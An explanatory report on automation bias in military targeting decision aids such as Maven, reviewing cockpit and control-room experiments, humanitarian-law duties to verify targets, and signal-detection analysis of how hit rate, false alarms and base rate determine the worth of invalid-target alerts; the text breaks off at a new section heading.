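# Automation bias in targeting decisions and the effect of warning alerts

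## Targeting decision aids and the errors people make with them

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of output, more than the machine's accuracy warrants. In military targeting it arises with decision-support systems, which provide information, labels, recommendations or alerts but leave the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack, whereas the same mistake in a decision-support system does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it. The safety of a decision-support system therefore depends on how people respond to it as well as on how often it is right.

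Suppose an operator is watching drone video of a village road. The software draws a yellow box around a parked lorry and labels it a rocket launcher. A panel beside the video ranks the aircraft that could destroy the lorry. Then a warning appears that the vehicle may be a civilian water tanker. The operator can approve the strike, reject it, or hold it and look for other evidence.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington think tank, describes Maven, the US military's main targeting platform. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes in live satellite or drone video, and people validate the labels. The user then compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the attack from the same screen. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, the United States used Maven to help strike more than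 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds across the whole force.

The warning is the least documented part of this scenario. The encyclopaedia article *Project Maven* mentions blue boxes around friendly forces and no-strike zones. CSIS describes the steps leading to a strike in detail but mentions no automatic alert against one.

### From intelligence to strike

Armed forces divide the work of targeting differently, but Blanchard and Bruun summarise several published doctrines in four phases. Commanders set the goals; staff identify targets, build lists and choose weapons; a unit carries out the attack; and analysts assess the result. In practice the phases overlap and loop back. Software so far plays little part in setting goals. It is used a good deal to build target lists, for instance by comparing a person's movements and habits with those of suspected fighters. During the attack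 it can track a target or suggest a weapon, and afterwards it can help estimate the damage.

Targeting decision aids appeal to militaries because they save time and staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that 20 people in a US Army corps using Maven did the targeting work that had occupied 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. By early 2026, every US combatant command had licences for Maven.

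A single screen can combine several judgements that are legally distinct. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, describes three. The first, which Wolf calls legal qualification, is deciding which class of people or things is a lawful target, such as the active members of an armed group. The second, classification, is deciding whether a particular person or object belongs to that class. The third is identifying and locating the target, which means establishing that the person or building the force is about to hit is the one on the list. A mistake at any step can kill civilians, and care at one step does not make up for carelessness at another. In Wolf's hypothetical example, staff correctly judge a factory to be military, but the pilots attack from so high up that they hit a similar civilian factory instead.

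Classification often rests on proxies. Membership of the enemy's forces makes someone a lawful target, and a uniform is good evidence of that membership. When fighters don't wear uniforms, there are only weaker signs, which software can combine. *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024 that an Israeli system known as Lavender scored most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on the likelihood that they were militants. According to the report, the operator checked only whether each proposed target was a man. The report's accuracy is disputed, and Wolf uses it only as an illustration.

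This example shows how little a human check may add. Verification, strictly speaking, means checking a machine's output against independent evidence before acting. An operator can review the machine's own data and judge whether the result seems plausible, or can apply a test that the machine has not used. Checking the target's sex was a separate test, but any civilian man would pass it.

After classification, the software may rank the candidates by priority and compare their positions with a list of protected sites. This comparison needs current records. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite reports that US analysts knew they had outdated data on Minab, the Iranian town where a US strike hit a school in February 2026. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour. Woodcock and Dorsey disagree,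 arguing that people use the delays that such software removes to doubt and verify.

### Four kinds of help

Blanchard and Bruun sort these systems' outputs by whether they describe a situation, make a forecast or prescribe an action. Sorting the outputs by what they prompt the operator to do is more useful for studying errors.

- **Highlighting** draws attention to something without interpreting it, like a box around the lorry.
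- **Labelling** adds an interpretation: "rocket launcher".
- **Recommending** proposes an action, such as a strike by a particular aircraft.
- **Warning** gives a reason not to act.

Invalid-target alerts are the most important warnings here. These warnings or labels indicate to the operator that a proposed target may be invalid, meaning that the force must not strike it because it is civilian, protected, friendly or misidentified.

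Highlights, labels and recommendations usually push towards a strike. A highlight draws attention to a vehicle the operator might have missed, a label removes doubt about what it is, and a recommendation leaves the operator with little to do except consent. A warning, by contrast, concerns a target that has already been proposed, and an operator who heeds it holds fire. The same habit of deferring to the machine can therefore kill people or spare them, depending on whether it recommends a strike or warns against one. The consequences of a mistake also differ. A force that wrongly spares a launcher may get another chance at it, or may come under fire from it first, but a mistaken strike on a water tanker cannot be undone.

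Some alerts restrain operators, such as a label reading "ambulance", but others prompt them to act. The Israeli system "Where's Daddy?" reportedly used mobile-phone locations to alert operators when a listed person had reached a given place, so that they could attack. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, object to the common picture of these aids as harmless assistants. They argue that reported Israeli systems already take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and may leave the human with little real say.

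### Errors of trust and distrust

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two main forms of the bias. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine output despite available evidence against it, as when the operator approves the strike on the supposed rocket launcher although the video shows villagers filling buckets from it. An omission error is failing to notice or act on a problem because the machine gave no alert, as when the operator does not question the buckets because no warning appears.

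People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice that would have improved the decision. For example, an operator who trusts only the naked eye might dismiss a correct warning about the tanker. Kahn and colleagues include one case, the US Navy's Aegis combat system, in which bias against the automation caused the harm.

Operators respond to the absence of an alert as well as to its presence, so describing their behavior takes two further terms. Compliance is acting on an alert when it sounds, as when a warning appears and the operator holds the strike. Reliance is treating the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well, as when no warning appears for the next vehicle and the operator approves the strike without checking again. Neither is an error in itself. Alerts are meant to be followed when they are correct, and some reliance may be reasonable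 if the detector misses almost nothing. Much research on AI advice uses "reliance" for following any advice, which hides this distinction.

How much an operator should trust an alert depends on its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. Three rates determine this value: the hit rate (the share of invalid targets that the alert flags), the false-alarm rate (the share of valid targets that it wrongly flags), and the base rate (the share of all proposed targets that are invalid). If invalid targets are rare, even a good detector can have a low positive predictive value.

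### Four outcomes of advice

An aid's advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can follow or reject it. The consequences of each combination depend on whether the aid advised a strike or warned against one.

| | Machine recommends a strike | Machine warns that the target is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | Valid target struck | Invalid target spared |
| Right advice, rejected | Valid target left alone | Invalid target struck despite the warning |
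| Wrong advice, followed | Invalid target struck | Valid target left alone |
| Wrong advice, rejected | Invalid target spared | Valid target struck |

Following wrong advice is a commission error only if the operator had evidence against it. Otherwise, the fault lies with the machine or the people who fielded it. The table does not include omission errors because they begin when the aid gives no advice.

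An operator who approves every recommendation gets all the valid targets right and all the invalid ones wrong, and one who rejects every recommendation does the reverse. Becoming more or less willing to approve recommendations in general only trades one kind of mistake for the other. Using an aid well means following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance, defines "appropriate reliance" by a person's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

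Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether people have that ability. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced, with advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. People who saw only the AI's overall verdict decided correctly 61.8% of the time. Those who also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with an explanation, decided correctly 66.9% of the time.

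The second group did better overall because the fuller display made people more inclined to agree with an AI that was right three times in four, not because they were better at judging its advice. When the AI was right, the first group followed it in 67.8% of cases and the second in 77.4%. When it was wrong, the first group overrode it in 43.8% of cases and the second in only 35.4%. Agreeing every time would have raised accuracy to 75%. A targeting officer who did the same would strike every invalid target that the machine recommended. Judging car prices is very different from targeting, but the same breakdown of outcomes applies to any yes-or-no decision made with advice.

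A person who follows advice might have made the same choice without it, so agreement alone does not show that the advice had an effect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore compares each person's decisions before and after the advice. It counts only cases in which the advice contradicted the first decision, because the other cases can't show whether the advice changed anything.

### The legal minimum

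International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, treats the table's bad outcomes differently. It forbids attacks on civilians and requires care to avoid them, but it imposes no general duty to strike every valid target. The main text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 48, the parties to a conflict may direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time.

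Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 requires attackers, in case of doubt, to presume that objects normally in civilian use, such as houses, schools and places of worship, are not serving a military purpose.

Article 57, on precautions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. The force must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but Wolf thinks the duty to verify is probably also customary law, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists the duty to cancel as a customary rule.

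The word "feasible" is open to interpretation. Wolf takes it to require a precaution when the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage, such as a slower operation or more missed targets. Halving the errors of a system that misclassifies two in ten proposed targets would justify much more delay than halving the errors of one that misclassifies one in a hundred. But Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot use lack of time as an excuse.

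The protocol is older than all of this software, and it does not define how much evidence makes a target's civilian character "apparent". An alert is relevant first because it is information, and Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on the law of war, stresses that a force must take account of information about civilians before every attack and may not rely on earlier estimates alone. A credible alert may also raise enough doubt to trigger the presumption of civilian status, even if it is too weak to settle the matter. Finally, an alert gives the operator something specific to check. Checking whether one particular lorry carries water is a smaller task than re-examining everything on the road, so it is more likely to be feasible.

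An alert also affects responsibility after a strike. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that the lawfulness of a strike depends partly on whether the commander knew, or should have known, of the risk to civilians. A logged warning makes it hard for the commander to claim not to have known.

An alert does not always make a target's status apparent. If most of a system's alerts are false, another alert is weak evidence, though it can still justify a quick look. The absence of an alert does not legally excuse the operator from verifying a target, because the duty to verify applies to every target.

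## Why people accept a machine's recommendation

The duty to verify a target protects civilians only if the operator takes in the evidence a check produces. Experiments since the 1990s show that people with an automated aid often miss such evidence, even when it is on their screen. Psychologists have proposed several causes, and most of the experiments that distinguish between them took place in simulated cockpits and control rooms.

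### The founding experiment

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, the first direct comparison of people doing the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. Aviation Today summarises the results in *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment, since the design, number of participants and error rates match.

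Eighty students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and the map were always right.

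The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, gave no prompt for six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that had no prompt (omission errors), whereas students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions (commission errors), although the gauges or the map contradicted them, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. The commission errors have no control group, because students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow.

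Even so, the aid improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 events on average, compared with 83.7 for students without it. On the 88 events that the aid announced correctly, students with the aid got about 83 right and those without it got about 72. This gain of 11 outweighed the roughly six extra errors that the aid caused. But a person who always obeyed the aid would have got 88 events right. The students' own judgement added almost nothing to that total, because they caught between five and six of the aid's 12 failures but got about five of its correctly announced events wrong.

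### Competing explanations

The simplest explanation is that people save mental effort by accepting the recommendations of an aid that is usually right instead of checking them. If so, people should check less when checking takes more work. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found a small effect of this kind in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Their participants supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants carried out 97.6% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough to confirm a diagnosis, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system.

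Another explanation is that people believe the machine is more competent than they are. If so, they should side with it even after noticing contrary evidence. Skitka tested this by asking 70 students to imagine they were pilots. The flight computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. Each student first had to state correctly what each source recommended. They then chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which gave different figures for how often each source was right. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Students mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. Stories about a car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

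The choices were hypothetical, and stating each source's reliability may have encouraged unusually careful reasoning. Still, the bias disappeared once students had to register what the gauges showed. Skitka concludes that the commission errors in the simulator came mainly from failing to check the gauges, and only rarely from deciding to discount them. The simulator students also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%.

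Belief in the machine seems to matter for some people. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate made more commission errors, with a correlation of about 0.6. In the engine scenario, the average was zero, but one group leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes results from Skitka's group in which belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted who would follow wrong advice when the contrary data were easy to see, but only weakly when the data took effort to find.

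In the car and reactor scenarios, one source called for action and the other for carrying on as normal. Students leaned towards whichever source called for action, whether or not it was the automated aid. In the reactor version the average was 0.36 when the computer advised a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. Wrong instructions in the simulator always told people to do something, so part of what looks like deference to the aid may be a preference for acting. The preference depended on the risks, and disappeared in the car scenario when stopping meant pulling over in a dangerous neighbourhood. If it carries over to targeting, it would strengthen a recommendation to strike and weaken a warning to hold fire, but this is a guess because none of the scenarios asked anyone to take a life.

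Operators may also accept a recommendation because they feel that the aid shares the blame for mistakes. People tend to make less effort in a group than alone, and an operator may treat the aid as a colleague who has taken over part of the job. If so, people who feel that the aid has relieved them of responsibility should make more errors. Skitka found such a correlation, about as strong as the one for belief in the aid's accuracy. The students answered the questions about responsibility and accuracy after the session, though, so some may have been explaining away their mistakes.

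The same theory predicts that a human colleague would also make people less vigilant. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no difference in either kind of error. Perhaps both partners became less vigilant, which cancelled out the benefit of having a second person. But the student acting as co-pilot in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, and may have been too busy to help. The result is still a reason not to assume that a second reviewer will catch what the first one misses.

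Time pressure and competing tasks do not fully explain this, because the students without the aid had the same joystick task and missed only 3% of the events. Automation bias also occurs without competing tasks. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found it in people with only one task, such as looking for cancer in a scan or interpreting a heart trace. Still, a heavy workload may well make the bias worse.

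Some workloads leave no time to check a machine's recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors made under such conditions are not automation bias. They apply this to reports that Israeli analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on a target that Lavender proposed. If the analysts could not reasonably have verified the targets, the resulting deaths come from wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system. On this view, the fault lies more with whoever set the pace than with the analysts' psychology.

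### Looking without seeing

The remaining explanation is that attention drifts away from the raw data. This differs from effort-saving because the person may still check the data, but without full attention. In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey used this idea to connect research on complacency, which means monitoring an automated process too loosely because it usually works, with research on automation bias in people who receive advice. They argued that both usually occur because the operator trusts the machine too much, consciously or not, and gives less attention to the data that would expose a failure. The strength of the effect depends on the person, the situation and the machine.

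Manzey's later experiments with the space capsule illustrate this lapse. In the first, 56 engineering students trained for several hours before taking charge of the capsule. Fourteen diagnosed its faults unaided. The other 42 had one of three aids: one gave a diagnosis, one also listed the repair steps, and one carried out the steps once the student approved. The researchers told these students that the aid was not perfect and to check each diagnosis before acting on it.

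Each of the three aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students who used an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 unaided students diagnosed the same fault correctly. The share of students who accepted the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly among the three aids.

Most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at the evidence against it. The computer logs showed that 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed. Students who spotted the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace, as if the readings had confirmed the diagnosis.

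Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students to find out what people had taken in when they judged an automated aid's diagnosis. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. Eleven students accepted it. Six of them had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow had been much lower. Only one student knew about all the contrary evidence and followed the aid anyway, and he could not give a clear reason. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, four had comparable gaps in memory.

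The numbers are small, and the students answered the questions after making the decision, which may have changed what they remembered. Altered memory is harder to square with the unchanged reading times in the first experiment. Together, the two results make inattention a better explanation than a considered preference for the machine. They also mean that a computer log showing an officer opened the drone video before approving a strike proves little more than that the video was on the screen.

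### Good experience and a single failure

If trust draws attention away from the data, a run of correct advice should make the problem worse. Manzey and colleagues describe a loop in which each correct diagnosis raises the operator's trust, higher trust leads to less checking, and the operator checks even less when nothing goes wrong. A visible failure should have the opposite effect, and a stronger one.

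The second experiment tested both parts of this prediction. Half the students saw the aid make a mistake at the start. When it failed again at the end of the session, two of these 44 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Among students who worked through the longer sessions, those who had seen the early failure carried out 97.4% of the necessary checks, compared with 92.0% for the others. The students who had seen the early failure slowly regained trust as the aid kept working, but they continued to check.

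The evidence for the effect of good experience is weaker. Students who saw no early failure reported growing trust as the correct diagnoses accumulated. But six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and only three of 22 did so after 20. The difference was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction to the prediction. In the first experiment, students opened fewer readings over time, but they dropped useful extras and still opened about 93.5% of the essential readings. This looks more like learning to check efficiently than growing careless.

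A two-hour laboratory session may be too short for carelessness to develop, since real operators work with a system for months or years. For now, the evidence that failures make people more careful is stronger than the evidence that successes make them less careful. Failures can also make people too distrustful. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes rejected its advice even though it outperformed them.

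### When better aids make people worse at catching mistakes

An aid that seldom fails gives its operators few reasons to stay alert. Making it more accurate can therefore make them more likely to miss each failure that does occur.

The total number of errors may fall all the same. Suppose one aid is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and its operators accept 40% of the mistakes. That makes 40 errors. A better aid is wrong in only 20 cases, but its operators have grown less watchful and accept 70% of the mistakes, which makes 14. The operators have become worse at their part of the job, and the system as a whole has improved. (This ignores correct advice that operators wrongly reject.)

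A smaller improvement in the machine could increase the number of mistakes that operators accept. If the new aid were wrong in 80 cases and operators accepted 70% of those mistakes, the total accepted would rise from 40 to 56. Safety depends on the number of machine mistakes multiplied by the share that operators accept, so a developer who reports only the number of machine mistakes has not shown that a new version is safer.

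Manzey's first experiment compared students who had a diagnostic aid with students who had none. During the part of the session when the aid was available, unaided students correctly diagnosed about 91% of the 18 ordinary faults, and aided students diagnosed nearly all of them correctly. The aid was wrong about one extra fault, and it misled more than two-fifths of its users. Even with that fault included, aided students averaged about 0.4 wrong diagnoses each, compared with about 1.7 for unaided students.

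This is encouraging for life-support systems, where every missed fault is a similar kind of mistake. In targeting, an aid could reduce total errors by helping operators find more rocket launchers, but also lead them to strike more water tankers by mistake.

### How general the effect is

How often people follow wrong advice varies widely. In the second capsule experiment, 4.5% of students who had already seen a failure followed wrong advice, while students in Skitka's simulator followed wrong instructions 65% of the time. Part of the variation may come from who takes part and how much they care.

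Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, looked at studies of AI systems that explain their advice. They count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers, who are paid by the task and gain from working fast, on questions in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more recruited people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their own work. Three studies of experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found none had also matched experts to familiar tasks. (The subtotals add up to ten, so the counts are approximate.)

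Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported bias may come from participants who had no reason to examine the advice. That is a fair criticism of studies on crowd workers, but a comparison of 13 studies cannot establish it because the studies differ in many other ways. For example, several of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present and may therefore lead them to rely on the machine.

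Many experts have also made these errors on familiar tasks. Aviation Today describes a study in which professional pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, then said in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In another simulator study, 75% of crews using an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of crews using a paper one.

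Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. The least experienced were the most likely to follow it. But in a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

The form of the advice may also matter. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on ice forming on an aircraft in flight. Compared with having no aid, pilots did better when the aid was right and worse when it was wrong. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only reported where the ice was. Manzey's own comparison of three aids found no such difference in commission errors (following wrong advice), so the question remains open.

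A targeting officer is more like these pilots and radiologists than like a crowd worker, having training, a stake in the result and a responsibility to check. The weaker bias in some expert studies is therefore encouraging, but it does not show that professionals are immune.

### Is deference a mistake?

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into a weak form, in which people follow the machine without consulting available evidence against it, and a strong form, in which they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence. They call the strong form epistemic deference, because the operator treats the machine as a higher authority on what is true. They object that such deference interferes with operators' ability to act as autonomous agents and compromises a duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high.

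Manzey's results complicate this division. Only one of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the second experiment clearly showed the strong form. The four who opened the readings without absorbing them fit neither description well. It is also hard to call them negligent in the ordinary sense, because they carried out every check their training required.

The obvious reply to the charge of faulty reasoning is that deferring to a better judge is rational. Suppose an aid answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, an operator does so 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the aid will be right in 14.25% of cases, and only the operator in 4.25%. They will therefore disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the aid will be right in 77% of those. An operator who knows this and nothing else should follow the aid, and insisting on their own opinion would be algorithm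 aversion.

But operators usually do have other evidence. Someone who can plainly see villagers filling buckets from a supposed rocket launcher will be right more than 85% of the time. If evidence that clear is right 99% of the time, the aid will be right in only 16% of the disagreements. Whether operators should defer therefore depends on how good their evidence is in each case, which they can't judge if they have stopped paying attention to it. The argument for deference also doesn't excuse the students in Skitka's simulator, who knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not.

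How accurate an aid needs to be also depends on the stakes. An aid that is right in 77% of disagreements with its user may be good enough for shutting a valve. If an aid that recommended strikes were also wrong in nearly one in four disagreements, its recommendations would leave a great deal of doubt about whether a target was civilian, and the law requires the attacker to resolve such doubt in the civilian's favour.

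Each operator can have good reason to defer to the machine every time, but then all of the machine's mistakes go through. An armed force that keeps a person in the process to catch those mistakes needs someone who examines the evidence closely enough to know when the system is wrong, and who will disagree with it then even though it is usually right.

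## How hit rate, false alarms and base rate decide what an alert is worth

A reviewer who must examine every proposed target closely will soon run short of time and attention. An invalid-target alert can help by picking out the cases most likely to be wrong, but under some conditions it can lead a force to strike more civilians than it would without one.

### Signals, noise and thresholds

Signal detection theory is the standard mathematics of yes-or-no decisions based on uncertain evidence. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the example of someone on a foggy street trying to tell whether a person is approaching. Footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of perfume combine into one number, the strength of the evidence. That number is usually higher when someone is there, but it varies, so it is sometimes high on an empty street and low when a person is approaching. The observer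 therefore has to choose a threshold and answer yes whenever the number exceeds it.

The signal for an invalid-target alert is an invalid target. The software turns its data into a score and sounds the alert if the score passes a threshold. If the target is invalid, an alert is a hit and no alert is a miss. If the target is valid, an alert is a false alarm and no alert is a correct rejection.

Sensitivity and the threshold determine how often each outcome occurs. Sensitivity is how well the scores separate invalid targets from valid ones. Psychologists measure it as d′ ("d prime"), the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. Better sensors or software can raise sensitivity, whereas lowering the threshold increases both hits and false alarms.

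Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested pilots with a simulated collision alert at two settings. The stricter setting flagged 78% of real conflicts and 29% of harmless encounters. The looser one flagged 91% and 47%. The two settings had almost the same sensitivity (d′ of about 1.3 and 1.4), although the looser one looks better on hit rate alone. An alert that sounded at every encounter would have a hit rate of 100% but would be useless, because it would not distinguish real conflicts from harmless encounters.

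### A thousand proposed targets

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are invalid, a base rate of 2%. A reviewer without an alert catches half of the invalid targets, and the force strikes the other ten. The force then installs an alert with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

The alert sounds for 18 of the 20 invalid targets and for 49 of the 980 valid ones. That makes 67 alerts, of which 18, or 27%, are correct. In general, if H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and p the base rate:

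positive predictive value = (H × p) / (H × p + F × (1 − p))

Most of the alerts are false because valid targets outnumber invalid ones by 49 to one. At that ratio, a 5% false alarm rate produces more false alerts than a 90% hit rate produces correct ones. The same thing happens in civilian systems. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, point out that even a sensitive collision alarm in a car will mostly sound when no collision is coming, because collisions are rare. According to Wickens and Colcombe, well over half of the conflict alarms in some air traffic control systems may be false.

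An alert that is right 27% of the time is still very informative, because the chance that a given target is invalid is only 2% before it sounds. When the alert does not sound, that chance falls to about 0.2% (2 invalid targets among 933). Overall accuracy is again a poor measure of the alert's worth, because the alert classifies 94.9% of the targets correctly, while a broken alert that never sounded would classify 98% correctly.

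The hit rate and false-alarm rate describe the alert, and they stay roughly constant as long as the kinds of target do. The positive predictive value also depends on the share of proposed targets that are misclassified. One of Wolf's two hypothetical systems misclassifies two in ten proposed targets, and the other misclassifies one in a hundred. The alert in the example would be right 82% of the time it sounded with the first system, but only 15% of the time with the second. If a force reduces the share of misclassified targets on its list, its alerts will therefore be right less often, even though the alert itself has not changed.

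Armed forces seldom know their base rate. In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia had struck many hundreds of targets "with very few errors". His remark leaves out the invalid targets that reviewers removed before a strike and any that nobody discovered afterwards.

### Where to put the threshold

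The best threshold follows from comparing the expected cost of sounding the alert with the expected cost of staying silent. Each score has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that score comes from an invalid target than from a valid one. Multiplying this ratio by p/(1 − p), the odds before anyone looked at the evidence, gives the odds that the target is invalid. Sounding the alert is worthwhile when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, the alert should sound when:

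likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

When an alert should sound depends partly on how much worse each mistake is than the correct decision about the same target. If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad by this measure, the alert in the example should sound only when the evidence was at least 49 times more likely to come from an invalid target than from a valid one. If a miss were 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the alert should sound when the evidence pointed even slightly towards an invalid target. Landy notes that airport baggage screeners face the same conflict, because bombs are rare enough to justify demanding strong evidence but destructive enough to justify acting on weak evidence.

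Because the formula includes the base rate, people with the same values should use different thresholds where base rates differ. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) illustrates this with a rather weak test for tuberculosis, treating a false positive as 1/400 as bad as a missed case. At a prevalence of 0.05%, the paper's figure for the United States, the test at its best threshold flags 1.6% of healthy people and finds 14% of the sick. In Lusaka province in Zambia, where the prevalence was 0.87%, the test at its best threshold flags 78% of healthy people and finds 96% of the sick. Similarly, a threshold tuned on one theatre's target list may be badly wrong for another's.

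The costs are a value judgement, so test data cannot supply them. Someone has to decide how many lost opportunities to hit a real launcher are worth accepting to avoid one strike on a water tanker. Kaivanto and Steel show that the formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the ratio of costs that would justify an existing threshold. The table gives this ratio for the invented alert at three thresholds, assuming that its sensitivity stays constant and that the scores of valid and invalid targets follow bell curves of equal width.

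| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Invalid targets flagged (of 20) | Valid targets flagged (of 980) | Alerts that are correct | A miss must be this many times as bad as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 0.8% | 14 | 8 | 64% | 3 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% | 29 |
| Loose | 95% | 10% | 19 | 98 | 16% | 83 |

The last column may not match what anyone believed. Kaivanto and Steel separate the values that would justify a threshold from the motives of whoever chose it. An engineer may have kept a factory default out of convenience, but the default has the same effects on the people in the tanker whatever the reason for keeping it.

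The formula puts civilian lives and missed launchers on a single scale. Some may object to that, and many people will reasonably refuse to write down a number. But even a force that declines to make the comparison has to set the threshold somewhere and accept the results. Moving it from the middle row to the loose one spares at most one more invalid target and flags 49 more valid ones.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the operator responds. If the operator checks fresh video for two minutes, a false alarm wastes two minutes, and a low threshold makes sense. If the operator drops the target, the force may lose its only chance at a launcher that is about to fire. Developers therefore can't choose a sensible threshold until they know what procedure will follow an alert. In practice, designers usually try to minimise misses, which leaves most warning systems prone to false alarms,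 as Wiczorek and Meyer observe in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*.

Letting operators adjust the threshold themselves may not solve the problem. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues had 72 engineering students set the threshold of a fault alarm in a simulated factory. In some batches, students lost 120 points for a missed fault and 50 for a false alarm; in others, the penalties were reversed. The best threshold, expressed as a likelihood ratio, was nearly six times as high when false alarms carried the larger penalty, but the students raised theirs by a factor of only about 1.6. Showing them how often the alarm and its silence would be correct helped them adjust to changes in the base rate, but not to changes in the penalties. People might weigh lives more carefully than points in a factory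 game. Still, the result supports having commanders and their lawyers decide in advance how to weigh misses against false alarms, rather than letting operators set the threshold.

### When an alert does harm

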